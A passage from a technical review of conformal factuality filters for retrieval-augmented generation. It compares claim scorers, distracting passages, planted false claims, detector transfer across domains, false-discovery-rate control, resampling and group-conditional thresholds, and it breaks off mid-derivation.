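Before the retriever added the Outlet page, both methods ranked the claims correctly. Afterwards, neither method distinguishes them, so no threshold can keep one and delete the other. More supporting sentences would help the average rule but not the conservative rule, under which one contradicting sentence outweighs any number of supporting ones. With the average rule, nine sentences scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.10 give an average of 0.865.

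The conservative rule becomes more likely to delete true claims as the text gets longer. If the entailment model wrongly labels 1% of sentences as contradicting a true claim, independently of each other, the rule deletes it 18% of the time with 20 sentences, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. But the rule has an advantage over maximum similarity, because it can delete a false claim that a passage refutes.

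Document entailment has no such simple rule, and an extra passage may move the score in either direction. Input length is also limited, and many models of this kind, including the original RoBERTa, read at most 512 tokens, or word pieces. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a paper on another hallucination detector, reports that examples in the RAGTruth collection average 801 tokens, with a maximum of 2,632. If the software cuts off the excess, even a harmless passage can push supporting text past the limit and cause the filter to delete a true claim. For example, if each passage has 200 tokens and the supporting passage comes second, it occupies tokens 201 to 400. A new passage placed before it moves it to tokens 401 to 600, and the model never reads its last 88 tokens.

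Longer contexts make hallucination detection harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a collection whose contexts average 9,300 characters and run as long as 94,000. ReDeEP, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, could not process 14 to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their contexts were too long.

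An operator can avoid the limit by splitting the text into chunks, scoring the claim against each one and keeping the highest score. But as with maximum similarity, if the threshold is fixed, each extra chunk can only help claims pass the filter, including false ones.

### Language-model confidence

If a language model rates claims without seeing the retrieved passages, distracting passages can't affect its scores once the answer is written. The scores will change only through random variation between runs. However, the model also can't check whether the passages support a claim, which is what the labels in a RAG filter usually record.

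If the model does see the passages, extra text can raise its confidence without giving it a reason to be more confident. *NOVA* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their answers when they were given the correct passage alone and when they were given other passages with it. Adding irrelevant or on-topic passages raised average confidence. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one left average confidence about the same, but it no longer matched how often the answers were right. Every type of added passage made the confidence scores less reliable, and contradictory passages reduced reliability the most.

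These models rated whole answers, which could also change with the passages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect on a claim scorer. If claim ratings behave similarly, irrelevant passages would raise the scores of some false claims above a fixed threshold. Contradictory passages would be harder to handle, because recalibration can't separate the false claims they support from true ones.

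### Comparing the scorers

Chen and colleagues compared confidence and entailment scorers using calibration data that matched the test data. With the guarantee in place, they mainly compared how much useful text the filter kept with each scorer. In most tests, gpt-5-nano wrote the answers. All the tests assumed a retriever that always finds the right text, so none included distracting passages.

Giving the scorer the reference text raised power for Qwen3-4B on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and more answers kept at least one claim, especially at strict targets. Chen and colleagues found the same benefit with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B, though it was smaller for SmolLM2. The prompt also differed slightly between the two conditions, because a model can highlight supporting evidence only when it has a text to search. The benefit would probably be smaller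 with noisy retrieval, since the scorer would also read the distracting passages.

They tried 16 prompts for the confidence scorers. Numeric ratings worked better than yes-or-no answers, probably because yes-or-no answers give many claims the same score, so a threshold can't separate them. Averaging five ratings of each claim also helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not consistently help.

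Larger scorers were not reliably better. Performance improved with size among the Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but showed no clear relationship to size for SmolLM2, and some larger Qwen3 models did worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter version. At a 95% target, that smallest Qwen3 model was about as likely as the 32-billion-parameter one to preserve enough information to answer the question, on all three collections. Every scorer had low power at that strict a target, so a better one would be hard to distinguish. The largest scorer was gpt-oss-120b, so the results do not show how well current frontier models would score claims.

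On the FActScore biographies, document entailment matched or beat language-model confidence in every setting tested. Results on mathematics problems were mixed. Confidence scorers had higher power and left fewer answers empty, but with some models document entailment was better at preserving enough information to answer the question. Factuality was similar for both types. One likely reason for the difference between domains is that a Wikipedia page states most facts in a biography directly, while the mathematics references lack worked solutions. They may contain no sentence that supports a correct step, but a language model can still check the step directly.

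Chen and colleagues report that entailment scorers need over 100 times less computation than language models. Their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give a wider range:

| Model | Arithmetic operations (trillions) | Multiple of DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (document entailment) | 0.49 | 1 |
| RoBERTa (sentence entailment) | 1.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 |
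| DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | 306 |

The paper applies the 100-fold claim to gpt-oss-20b in particular, but the table gives a ratio of 29. Averaging five ratings per claim, as in several of its experiments, would raise the ratio to about 147 if the model reprocessed the prompt each time. The saving is large in either case, because the filter has to score every claim in every answer.

All these comparisons depend on claim labels from gpt-5-nano, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues show how much automatic labels can distort a test. They measured detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.929 against labels from a commercial language model, but only 0.692 against human labels. Two language models can agree because they make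 the same mistakes. If gpt-5-nano shares mistakes with the language-model scorers, its labels inflate their scores, and the small entailment model may be better than its results suggest.

### Testing detectors in new domains

Most of the recent evidence on new domains comes from detectors that judge whole answers, but many of these detectors use the same kinds of scores as claim filters.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) used conformal calibration, repeated for each collection, to set thresholds that should catch 95% of hallucinated answers, then measured how many faithful answers the detector wrongly flagged. The detector's score combined embedding similarity, entailment and word-level similarity.

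| Collection | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

A detector that flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of hallucinations and flag 95% of faithful answers. The score was no more useful than that detector on HaluEval and only a little more useful on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.2% to 94.5%, so the score may have been barely better than chance. The WikiBio figure is even less certain, because 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, leaving about 19 faithful ones.

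Sinha concludes that embeddings and entailment models can recognize synthetic hallucinations but not real ones. However, HaluEval's hallucinations are also synthetic, since its creators prompted a model to write incorrect answers, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. Their detector, fine-tuned on HaluEval, reached an F1 of 0.996, so these hallucinations are easy to recognize with suitable training. Sinha's test shows that some scores fail on plausible wrong answers, but it doesn't rule out that other methods of this type can detect real errors. In the same test, a combination of two entailment models caught 93.2% of HaluEval's hallucinations while flagging 57% of its faithful answers, which is far from good but clearly better than chance.

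Sinha also presents GPT-4o-mini as proof that reasoning can solve the task, because it flagged only 7% of faithful answers (11% in an appendix). But it caught only 67% of the hallucinations, and nobody had calibrated it to meet the 95% target. It still did much better than the embedding score, which Sinha estimates would flag about 78% of faithful answers at the same catch rate. Sinha also argues that hallucinations scored higher than faithful answers on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval, which contradicts the reported averages, where hallucinations scored higher on both.

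The threshold was 0.474 for Natural Questions and 0.060 for HaluEval. HaluEval's hallucinations had an average score of 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If those scores follow a bell curve, the Natural Questions threshold would catch only about 16% of them. Recalibrating raised the catch rate to the target, but the filter then also flagged every faithful answer.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared prompted hallucinations with natural ones more directly. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, shows the F1 score of a detector that flags every answer.

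| Collection | Hallucinations | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | Flagging every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth (questions only) | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 | 0.31 |
| Dolly | Natural | not tested | 0.651 | 0.61 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on prompted hallucinations, but on TRIVIA+ it did slightly worse than prompting Claude. The last column matters because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. The judge scored higher on Dolly than on RAGTruth, but on Dolly it barely beat a detector that flags everything.

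Detectors also did worse on TRIVIA+ when the context was long. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on those over 5,000, and the judge's fell from 0.712 to 0.621. The long contexts come with different questions and may have a different rate of hallucination, so length alone may not explain the drop. Still, operators who retrieve more passages may find that detection gets worse.

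### Moving a trained detector

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues did not train on one collection and test on another, which they left to future work. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues had already done this for detectors that read a model's internal activations, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

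On Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.732 overall but lower values on each of the three tasks: 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summarization and 0.395 on writing text from structured data. The overall value was higher because Llama-2-7B hallucinated much more often in its answers about structured data (86%) than in its answers to questions (52%) or its summaries (46%). A detector can therefore do well overall by recognizing the task. A rule that flagged every structured-data answer and no others had an overall AUC of 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's.

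When a claim filter is calibrated on a mixture of tasks, its scores may mainly reflect which task an answer belongs to. The overall results will then look good, but the scores will be little help in separating true claims from false ones within an answer. An operator can detect this by measuring each task separately.

Performance fell close to chance when Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Five detectors had overall AUCs between 0.485 and 0.552. On Llama-3-8B's answers in the Dolly collection, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

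Recalibration can't make a claim scorer this weak useful. If every answer contains exactly one false claim and the scores are random, a filter with a 90% target has to delete 90% of all claims to catch the false one often enough. It would meet its target, but with a power of only 10%.

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) compared detectors' performance on CoQA, a set of conversational questions used without retrieval, with their performance on RAG systems built on TriviaQA and RAGTruth. Most trained detectors did clearly worse on the RAG systems. Methods that need no training also did worse, so part of the drop probably came from the RAG setting being harder rather than from the shift away from the training data. The paper reports that its own detector, SpikeScore, held up well.

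Other evidence is more encouraging. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that also uses a model's internal activations. After training on RAGTruth, it did significantly better on two other datasets, AggreFact and TofuEval, than a language model prompted to reason step by step. Detectors trained on either of those datasets transferred less well. The paper attributes RAGTruth's advantage to its more varied examples.

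The disagreement with Dubanowska and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. AggreFact and TofuEval both consist of summaries, and summarization is one of RAGTruth's three tasks, so RAGLens had trained on similar material. Beating a prompted model is also a lower standard than matching performance in the original domain. Training on varied material probably helps, but an operator still has to test the scorer on labelled answers from the new domain.

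## Experiments with false claims and noisy retrieval

An operator may calibrate a filter on accurate answers and later need to use it on much less accurate ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues planted false claims in finished answers. They split answers that a model had written from a correct reference text into claims. They then gave gpt-5-nano each claim, along with the question and the text, and told it to rewrite the claim as a plausible hallucination. For example, the claim that Michael Scott manages the Scranton branch might become a claim that he manages the Stamford branch. In a second prompt, they asked the model whether it could have produced the new claim itself, and had it write another if it answered no.

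Chen and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with planted false ones and left the calibration answers clean. With Qwen3-4B on biographies, factuality dropped sharply below the target as the planted share grew. The same happened with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and on Natural Questions and mathematics problems. Mathematics was especially vulnerable, with factuality dropping rapidly even at 10%. They attribute this to small changes in numbers, which are hard to spot. The lack of worked solutions in their mathematics references probably makes the problem worse.

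The second prompt makes planted claims harder to detect than careless edits would be, but not as hard as possible, because it selects claims that gpt-5-nano rates as believable, while other models do the scoring. An attacker would look for false claims that the deployed scorer rates highly. Planting a mistake in a calculation also leaves the later steps unchanged, whereas a natural mistake usually carries over into them.

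### Why factuality falls so quickly

One surviving false claim is enough to make an answer fail. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each claim is false with probability 0.1, and the filter keeps half of the false ones. Each claim then has a 0.05 chance of being a false claim that survives. If the claims are independent, the chance that the answer has no such claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the filter also keeps 80% of the true claims, the false share of everything it keeps is only

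0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 6.5%.

A reader who checked the remaining claims one at a time would find few errors, yet four in ten answers would fail. The same filter would do much worse with more false claims:

| Claims that are false before filtering | Answers with no false claim left | False share of the kept claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 26% | 17.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 38.5% |

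Factuality would fall even faster in the experiment, because Chen and colleagues planted the same share of false claims in every answer. With ten true claims and a planted share of 10%, every answer has exactly one planted claim, and only 50% of the answers pass. If claims were false independently of one another, some answers would have no false claims, and 60% would pass.

A clean calibration set can also produce a threshold that deletes nothing, as in the earlier calculation for TriviaQA at an 80% target. The filter then keeps every planted claim, and if each answer has at least one, factuality drops to zero. A stricter target forces the filter to delete claims, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues saw factuality recover at very high targets, though power fell steeply.

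The filter's false positive rate, the share of false claims that survive, depends on the scorer. In the example with 10% false claims, cutting this rate from 50% to 25% would raise factuality from 60% to 78%. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three scorers: a language model's confidence without the reference text, its confidence with the text, and entailment. Confidence with the text generally had the highest power and was more robust when the experimenters added deliberate hallucinations. Entailment had the lowest false positive rate under those conditions.

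Both results could occur if the entailment scorer just makes the filter delete more claims, whether true or false. A low false positive rate is an advantage only if the filter doesn't delete true claims at the same rate. The ranking also differs somewhat from that of Chen and colleagues, who found that document entailment matched or beat confidence on biographies without planted claims. Neither study shows that one type of scorer is best in general, and Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the scorers they tested is robust to planted claims.

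### Calibrating with planted claims

An operator who expects many false claims could plant some in the calibration answers too. Chen and colleagues tested this with planted claims making up 25% of the test answers and 10%, 25% or 50% of the calibration answers. With 10% in the calibration answers, factuality was still far below the target. With 25%, it reached the target, as the theory predicts when the same process produces both sets. With 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

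The matched filter left many more answers empty than a filter calibrated and tested on clean answers. The non-empty rate fell most on mathematics problems, and on Natural Questions the filter often returned nothing. Many planted claims scored as high as true claims, so a threshold high enough to remove the planted ones also removed the true ones.

The ten-claim example shows how much the filter's performance depends on guessing the right share of false claims. Let s be the chance that a false claim survives. To meet a 90% target when a quarter of the claims are false, the filter needs (1 − 0.25 × s)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives an s of 4.2%. The table repeats this calculation for the three calibration shares and applies each threshold to answers in which 25% of the claims are false. The last column assumes that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width with centres one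 standard deviation apart.

| False share in calibration | False claims that may survive | Factuality in deployment | True claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 77% | 40% |
| 25% | 4.2% | 90% | 23% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 95% | 15% |

Underestimating the share of false claims breaks the filter's guarantee, while overestimating it makes the filter discard true claims unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the real share in practice. An operator could estimate it by labelling a sample of answers from deployment, but those answers would make a better calibration set than answers with planted errors. Planting errors is therefore most useful before launch, as a safety margin.

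The planted errors must also be about as convincing as the real ones. If they are easier to recognize, the threshold will be too low. The difference in difficulty can be extreme. Sinha tested a detector that worked on swapped answers but failed on HaluEval.

### Limiting the false share instead

In the first example, 40% of answers failed although only 6.5% of the kept claims were false. An operator who cares more about the share of false claims could use *CiteGuard* (ICML 2026). It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsupported claims among those the system keeps.

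The method first turns each claim's score into a p-value, which is small if unsupported claims rarely score that high. In the standard conformal version, the p-value is (c+1)/(m+1), where m is the number of unsupported calibration claims and c is the number of those that score at least as high as the new claim.

*CiteGuard* then applies one of two established rules for testing many hypotheses at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cutoff. For ten claims and a limit of 10%, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. The rule finds the last p-value that is no larger than its cutoff, then keeps the claim with that p-value and all claims before it. Suppose the p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.011, 0.025, 0.03, 0.045, 0.06, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The rule keeps the first seven claims, because the seventh p-value is below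 its cutoff of 0.07 and the last three are above theirs.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. It would keep only two of these claims, but it is valid under any dependence among the p-values.

On Natural Questions and FEVER, a collection of statements to check against Wikipedia, 28–31% of the claims produced by ordinary RAG were unsupported. With a limit of 10%, *CiteGuard* brought this share below the limit and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. That is far more than answer-level filters usually keep at strict targets, but the guarantee is weaker. If 9% of the kept sentences were unsupported, and these were distributed independently across ten-sentence answers, only 39% of the answers would contain none.

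*CiteGuard* also assumes exchangeability, but it should tolerate new questions that lead to more false claims better than an answer-level filter does. If the scores of these claims follow the same distribution as those of the false calibration claims, standard p-values remain valid, and so does the limit on the share of false claims. An answer-level filter would miss its target, because each answer would have more chances to fail. If the new false claims are also more convincing than the old ones, their p-values will be too small, and *CiteGuard* will keep too many of them.

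### What a distracting passage would change

Chen and colleagues call the false claims they planted "distractors" and cite research on models misled by irrelevant text. However, their experiment included no distracting passages. They assumed a perfect retriever, so the generator and every scorer that used a text read only the right text. They added the false claims after the answer was complete. The experiment therefore measures what happens when answers contain more errors, whatever the cause.

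Errors caused by a bad passage may be harder to filter than planted claims. A good scorer has grounds to reject a planted claim, because the reference text doesn't support it and often contradicts it. But if the page about Northgate Outlet leads the generator to write "14 days", the scorer's evidence will include the same page, which appears to support the claim.

On the other hand, a bad passage may do less damage to measured factuality, because its effects are likely to be concentrated in a few answers. Suppose 10% of claims are false and the filter keeps half of the false ones. If every ten-claim answer has one false claim, 50% of answers have none left after filtering. If one fifth of the answers have five false claims each and the rest have none, the figure is about 81%. A generator may also refuse to answer when the evidence is poor, which planted claims can't simulate.

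No published experiment appears to have calibrated a claim filter on answers from clean passages and then tested it on answers from distracting ones. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, come closest, but their method selects evidence and does not delete claims. For each claim, it returns a set of passages that may support it and a set that may refute it. If any retrieved passages support the claim, the support set contains at least one of them with probability 1−α, and the same holds for the refutation set and passages that refute the claim.

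They tested the method on VitaminC, which pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. They added six irrelevant passages to each claim's existing ones, chosen either at random or by a keyword search for passages that resembled the claim. With a 90% target, the support set contained a valid passage for 92.1% of the claims in both cases. The type of added passage could not have affected this result, because the entailment model scores each passage separately and the valid passages were still present. The keyword-search passages made the support sets slightly larger, at 3.58 passages on average compared with 3.26 for the random ones. In both cases, fewer than half of the passages in a set were labelled as supporting the claim.

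A claim filter has no such protection, because it fails when a false claim scores too high, and an added passage can raise that score.

Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small live test, with thresholds calibrated on VitaminC's labelled passages. A keyword search retrieved eight passages for each of 60 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote answers containing 194 claims. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the evidence. The search had found support for only 18 claims, and the method included a supporting passage for 17 of them. But it also judged 54.5% of the claims without labelled support to be "supported". The method abstained on none of the 142 claims for which the search had found neither support nor refutation.

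One reason is that the support threshold was very low. To avoid missing real support, the method accepted any passage that the entailment model rated at least about 8% likely to support the claim. With eight passages per claim, one will often pass by accident. The verdict carries no guarantee, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. The result is also a poor guide to how a claim filter would perform, since a claim filter sets its threshold to keep false claims out. In addition, 170 of the 194 claims were remarks about information missing from the retrieved text, which few users would call answers.

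A direct test would be to calibrate the filter on answers generated from clean passages, add distracting passages only for the test questions, and label the new answers. Rescoring the old answers with the added passages would separate any loss caused by the scorer from any loss caused by the generator.

### Calibrating on the same noisy retrieval

If retrieval was already noisy when the operator collected the calibration answers, the threshold accounts for that noise. This was the case in the multi-hop study by Rehman and Yeh, who randomly split each set of 60 answers into calibration and test halves 100 times. Both halves therefore shared the same retriever and the same kinds of bad passages.

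Across two models and three collections, the filter came close to its targets:

| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | 55.60–76.03% | 88.70–91.33% | 95.80–97.20% |
| Claim retention | 100% | 19.73–60.31% | 4.41–31.09% |
| Non-empty rate | 100% | 31.97–78.03% | 9.70–51.40% |

Factuality exceeded the 95% target in every case because, with only 30 calibration answers, the threshold for this target is the largest calibration score. The expected factuality is therefore 30/31, or 96.8%. Every target above 29/31 (93.5%) and up to 30/31 gives the same threshold, so targets of 94% and 96% produce the same filter.

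In half of all random splits, the highest-scoring unsupported claim from the 60 answers falls into the calibration half and sets the threshold. In another quarter, the threshold comes from the answer whose top unsupported claim ranks second. One or two labelling mistakes could therefore change claim retention considerably for a whole collection. The 100 splits don't reduce this uncertainty, because they all reuse the same 60 answers.

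This matters when comparing retrieval methods. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, so the model can stay fixed while the retrieval changes. The table gives the model's results at the 95% target.

| Questions | Retrieval | Non-empty rate | Claim retention | Factuality among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Single search | 20.97% | 11.10% | 88.51% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 22.00% | 8.35% | 90.83% |
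| HotpotQA | Agentic | 38.73% | 27.06% | 93.26% |
| Natural Questions | Multi-hop | 31.90% | 14.94% | 92.63% |
| Natural Questions | Agentic | 21.00% | 11.77% | 91.47% |
| TriviaQA | Multi-hop | 51.40% | 28.17% | 93.78% |
| TriviaQA | Agentic | 60.17% | 39.13% | 94.56% |

Agentic retrieval did better on HotpotQA and TriviaQA but worse on Natural Questions. Because each threshold is based on so few claims, these differences may be mostly chance, and Rehman and Yeh don't present the studies as a direct comparison. They also changed the scorer in the agentic study, where it compares each passage with the search query that first found it instead of the user's original question.

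The new rule is fairer to passages that matter only for an intermediate step, but it could also favour distracting passages. If the agent mistakenly searches for "Northgate Outlet returns", the Outlet's page will match that query very well, even though the customer asked about Northgate. Suppose, using the invented similarities from the earlier example, that the page has a similarity of 0.7 to the customer's question, 0.95 to the mistaken query and 0.9 to the false claim about a restocking fee. The new rule would raise the claim's score from 0.63 to about 0.86.

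The labels can also be wrong. A model uses the question, a reference answer and the retrieved passages to label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims count as factual. The reference answer should let the model detect a wrong final answer, but it helps little with side details. If a misleading passage supports a false detail, the model may label that detail as supported, and neither calibration nor testing will reveal the error.

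### Resampling instead of deleting

Deleting claims often leaves fragments, and at strict targets it leaves nothing. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, propose to generate several complete answers and choose among the ones that score well. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes a number of answers (20 in the experiments).
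2. A scorer rates each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are correct. The product of these ratings is the answer's score.
3. The method discards every answer that scores below a threshold.
4. It picks at random from the remaining answers and a standard refusal. The refusal starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 original answers share the other 90%.

If 8 of the 20 answers pass, they have a combined weight of 0.9 × 8/20 = 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the refusal. The method then refuses with probability 0.10/0.46, or 22%. If 3 pass, the probability is 43%, and if none do, the method always refuses.

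Calibration uses the same weights. If two of the eight passing answers contain a false claim, the error rate for that question is 0.09/0.46, or about 20%. The method averages these rates over the calibration questions, adds a small allowance for the new question, and takes the lowest threshold that keeps the total within α. Raising the threshold can discard a good answer before a bad one, which increases the error rate, so the method assigns each threshold the highest error rate found at that threshold or any higher one. The guarantee again holds on average over questions and requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable.

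Emmenegger and colleagues compared resampling with deletion on FActScore biographies and MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers without retrieval, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them and judged how useful the results were. Both methods met their factuality targets.

Resampling clearly did better than deletion on MATH. Deletion left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above because it removed steps that the rest of the solution needed. Resampling lost fewer complete solutions, and among the answers it gave, the share that were complete and correct rose with the target.

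When the system answered, GPT-5.4 rated the resampled biographies higher, mainly for completeness and helpfulness. When the ratings included refusals, deletion scored higher because the judge preferred a heavily cut biography to none. The biographies that resampling returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely factual. Deletion removes claims from most answers, whereas resampling tends to refuse hard questions and answer easy ones in full. The better choice depends on whether a partial answer is useful to users.

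Resampling also requires more labelling and computation than deletion. In each split, the experimenters held out 50 biographies for testing and calibrated on the other 632. With 20 answers per biography, resampling needed labelled claims for 12,640 answers, compared with 632 for deletion. In deployment, the system has to write and score 20 answers to every question.

The method has not been tested with retrieved passages, where its success would depend on how much the answers vary. If a misleading passage causes an error in only some of the 20 answers, the method can choose one of the others. If all 20 repeat the error, a scorer that detects it will reject them all and the user will get a refusal, but a scorer that relies on the same passage may accept them.

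## Setting thresholds for groups of questions

Deletion and resampling both guarantee factuality on average over all questions, so a filter can meet its target overall while missing it on one kind of question. When Cherian and colleagues used a single threshold to filter biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages were viewed less often.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, found similar gaps in three collections of answers. They grouped the biographies by page views, and all three collections by a risk index computed from the text alone. The index rises with long answers, lists, numbers and words such as "always" or "never", and falls with phrases that cite evidence. The table shows each group's factuality under a single threshold with an 80% target.

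| Answers | Grouped by | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Page views | 74% | 84% | 85% |
| Biographies | Risk index | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Medical answers | Risk index | 84% | 83% | 73% |
| Answers to experts' questions | Risk index | 95% | 91% | 87% |

Grouping the biographies by risk index reveals no problem, but grouping them by page views reveals an 11-point gap. An operator who finds equal factuality across one set of groups therefore can't conclude that the filter works equally well for every kind of question.

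### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to sort the calibration answers into groups and calculate a threshold for each, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. A new medical answer, for example, gets the medical threshold. The rank argument applies within each group because the new answer is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration answers in its group.

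If every group meets a 90% target, any mix of the groups does too, so the target is still met when the questions change from mostly easy to mostly hard. The calibration set also doesn't have to contain the groups in their natural proportions. An operator can label extra answers on a rare topic, as long as they are a random sample of the answers on that topic.

Feng and colleagues used this method in Conformal-RAG. They treated PopQA and HotpotQA, two collections of Wikipedia questions, as separate groups, and divided the medical benchmark MedLFQA into its five component collections. GPT-4o wrote the answers from retrieved text. In the medical groups, factuality was close to the target and varied slightly less between groups than with a baseline that used the language model's own confidence. The baseline's factuality was slightly below target on LiveQA when the target was under 80%, but LiveQA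 has only about 100 questions, so this may be chance.

In these experiments, the filter received each question's group label. A deployed system would need a classifier to assign the label, and the guarantee would then apply to the groups as the classifier assigns them. If the classifier puts half of all drug questions under "general health", the threshold for its "drugs" group gives no guarantee for those questions.

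### A threshold that follows the question's features

Setting a separate threshold for each group works poorly when groups overlap or are based on a feature with no natural boundaries, such as page views. Cherian and colleagues instead make the threshold a function of the question and the unfiltered answer. They build on a quantile regression method from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès.

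Ordinary regression fits a curve through the average of the data, while quantile regression fits one that a chosen share of the data lies below. For a claim filter, the data are the top false scores of the calibration answers, and the curve is the threshold. If r is an answer's top false score minus its threshold, the answer costs

(1−α) × r if r is positive, and α × |r| if r is negative.

At a 90% target, the penalty is 0.09 for a threshold that is too low by 0.1, but only 0.01 for one that is too high by 0.1. Raising a constant threshold by a small amount reduces the total penalty by 0.9 times that amount for each answer above it and increases it by 0.1 times that amount for each answer below. The total penalty is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when one answer in ten is above the threshold. This is the ordinary conformal threshold, apart from the correction for the new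 answer.

Now let the threshold be a weighted sum of features, such as a constant, the length of the question and an indicator that equals 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. The function class F is the set of all such weighted sums. At the lowest cost, no adjustment within F can improve the fit, so the same balance holds for every function f in F. Apart from answers that lie exactly on the curve,

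sum over answers of f(x) × (1 if a false claim survives, else 0, minus α) = 0.

The new answer must be part of this sum, but its top false score is unknown. The method therefore tries possible scores, refits the curve with each one, and takes as the threshold the highest score that does not exceed its own curve. Since the answers are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any term in the sum, so the average of its term is also zero:

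E[f(X) × (1 if the filtered answer is factual, else 0, minus (1−α))] = 0 for every f in F.

A small random adjustment for answers that lie on the curve makes the equation exact. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation is the ordinary average guarantee. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 elsewhere, the equation means that medical answers meet the target.

Suppose an operator has three yes-or-no features: medical, recent and multi-hop. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of features would require eight groups. The regression needs only four coefficients, one for the constant and one for each feature. It guarantees the target for medical questions, recent questions and multi-hop questions, but not for questions that are both medical and recent, unless the operator adds a feature for that combination.

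Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 8,516 people. A language model labelled the claims using Wikipedia passages. They counted a biography as acceptable if it had at most three false claims, because a stricter rule would have left some topics with only trivial guarantees. Biographies in Noh and colleagues' sample from the same collection averaged about 27 claims. Cherian and colleagues made the threshold a cubic function of page views. In each of 200 random splits, they calibrated it on 5,890 biographies and tested it on 2,500.

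The conditional method's results were close to the target in all five popularity bands, from under 100 views a month to over a million, while a single threshold gave uneven results. The conditional method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. The cubic function had no indicators for the five bands, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for each band.

Feng and colleagues call the method nearly impractical because it needs a new regression for every question. But when Noh and colleagues timed the method on 500 biographies, calibration took about 10 of the 1,644 seconds. Most of the rest went to scoring claims, which required generating several extra answers to each question.

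*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, CVPR 2026) applies the same kind of regression to sets of complete answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, samples several answers and returns a set meant to include at least one correct one. Hard questions therefore need a looser threshold, which admits more answers, whereas in a claim filter they need a stricter one. On question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, Ye and colleagues report factuality near the target across difficulty groups, with smaller sets than the baselines. A second version slightly lowers the permitted error rate in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance.

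### From a class of functions to a class of shifts

The equation for f also gives a guarantee under distribution shift. Let w(x) be the density ratio of an input x. Under covariate shift,

factuality in deployment = E[w(X) × (1 if the filtered answer is factual, else 0)],

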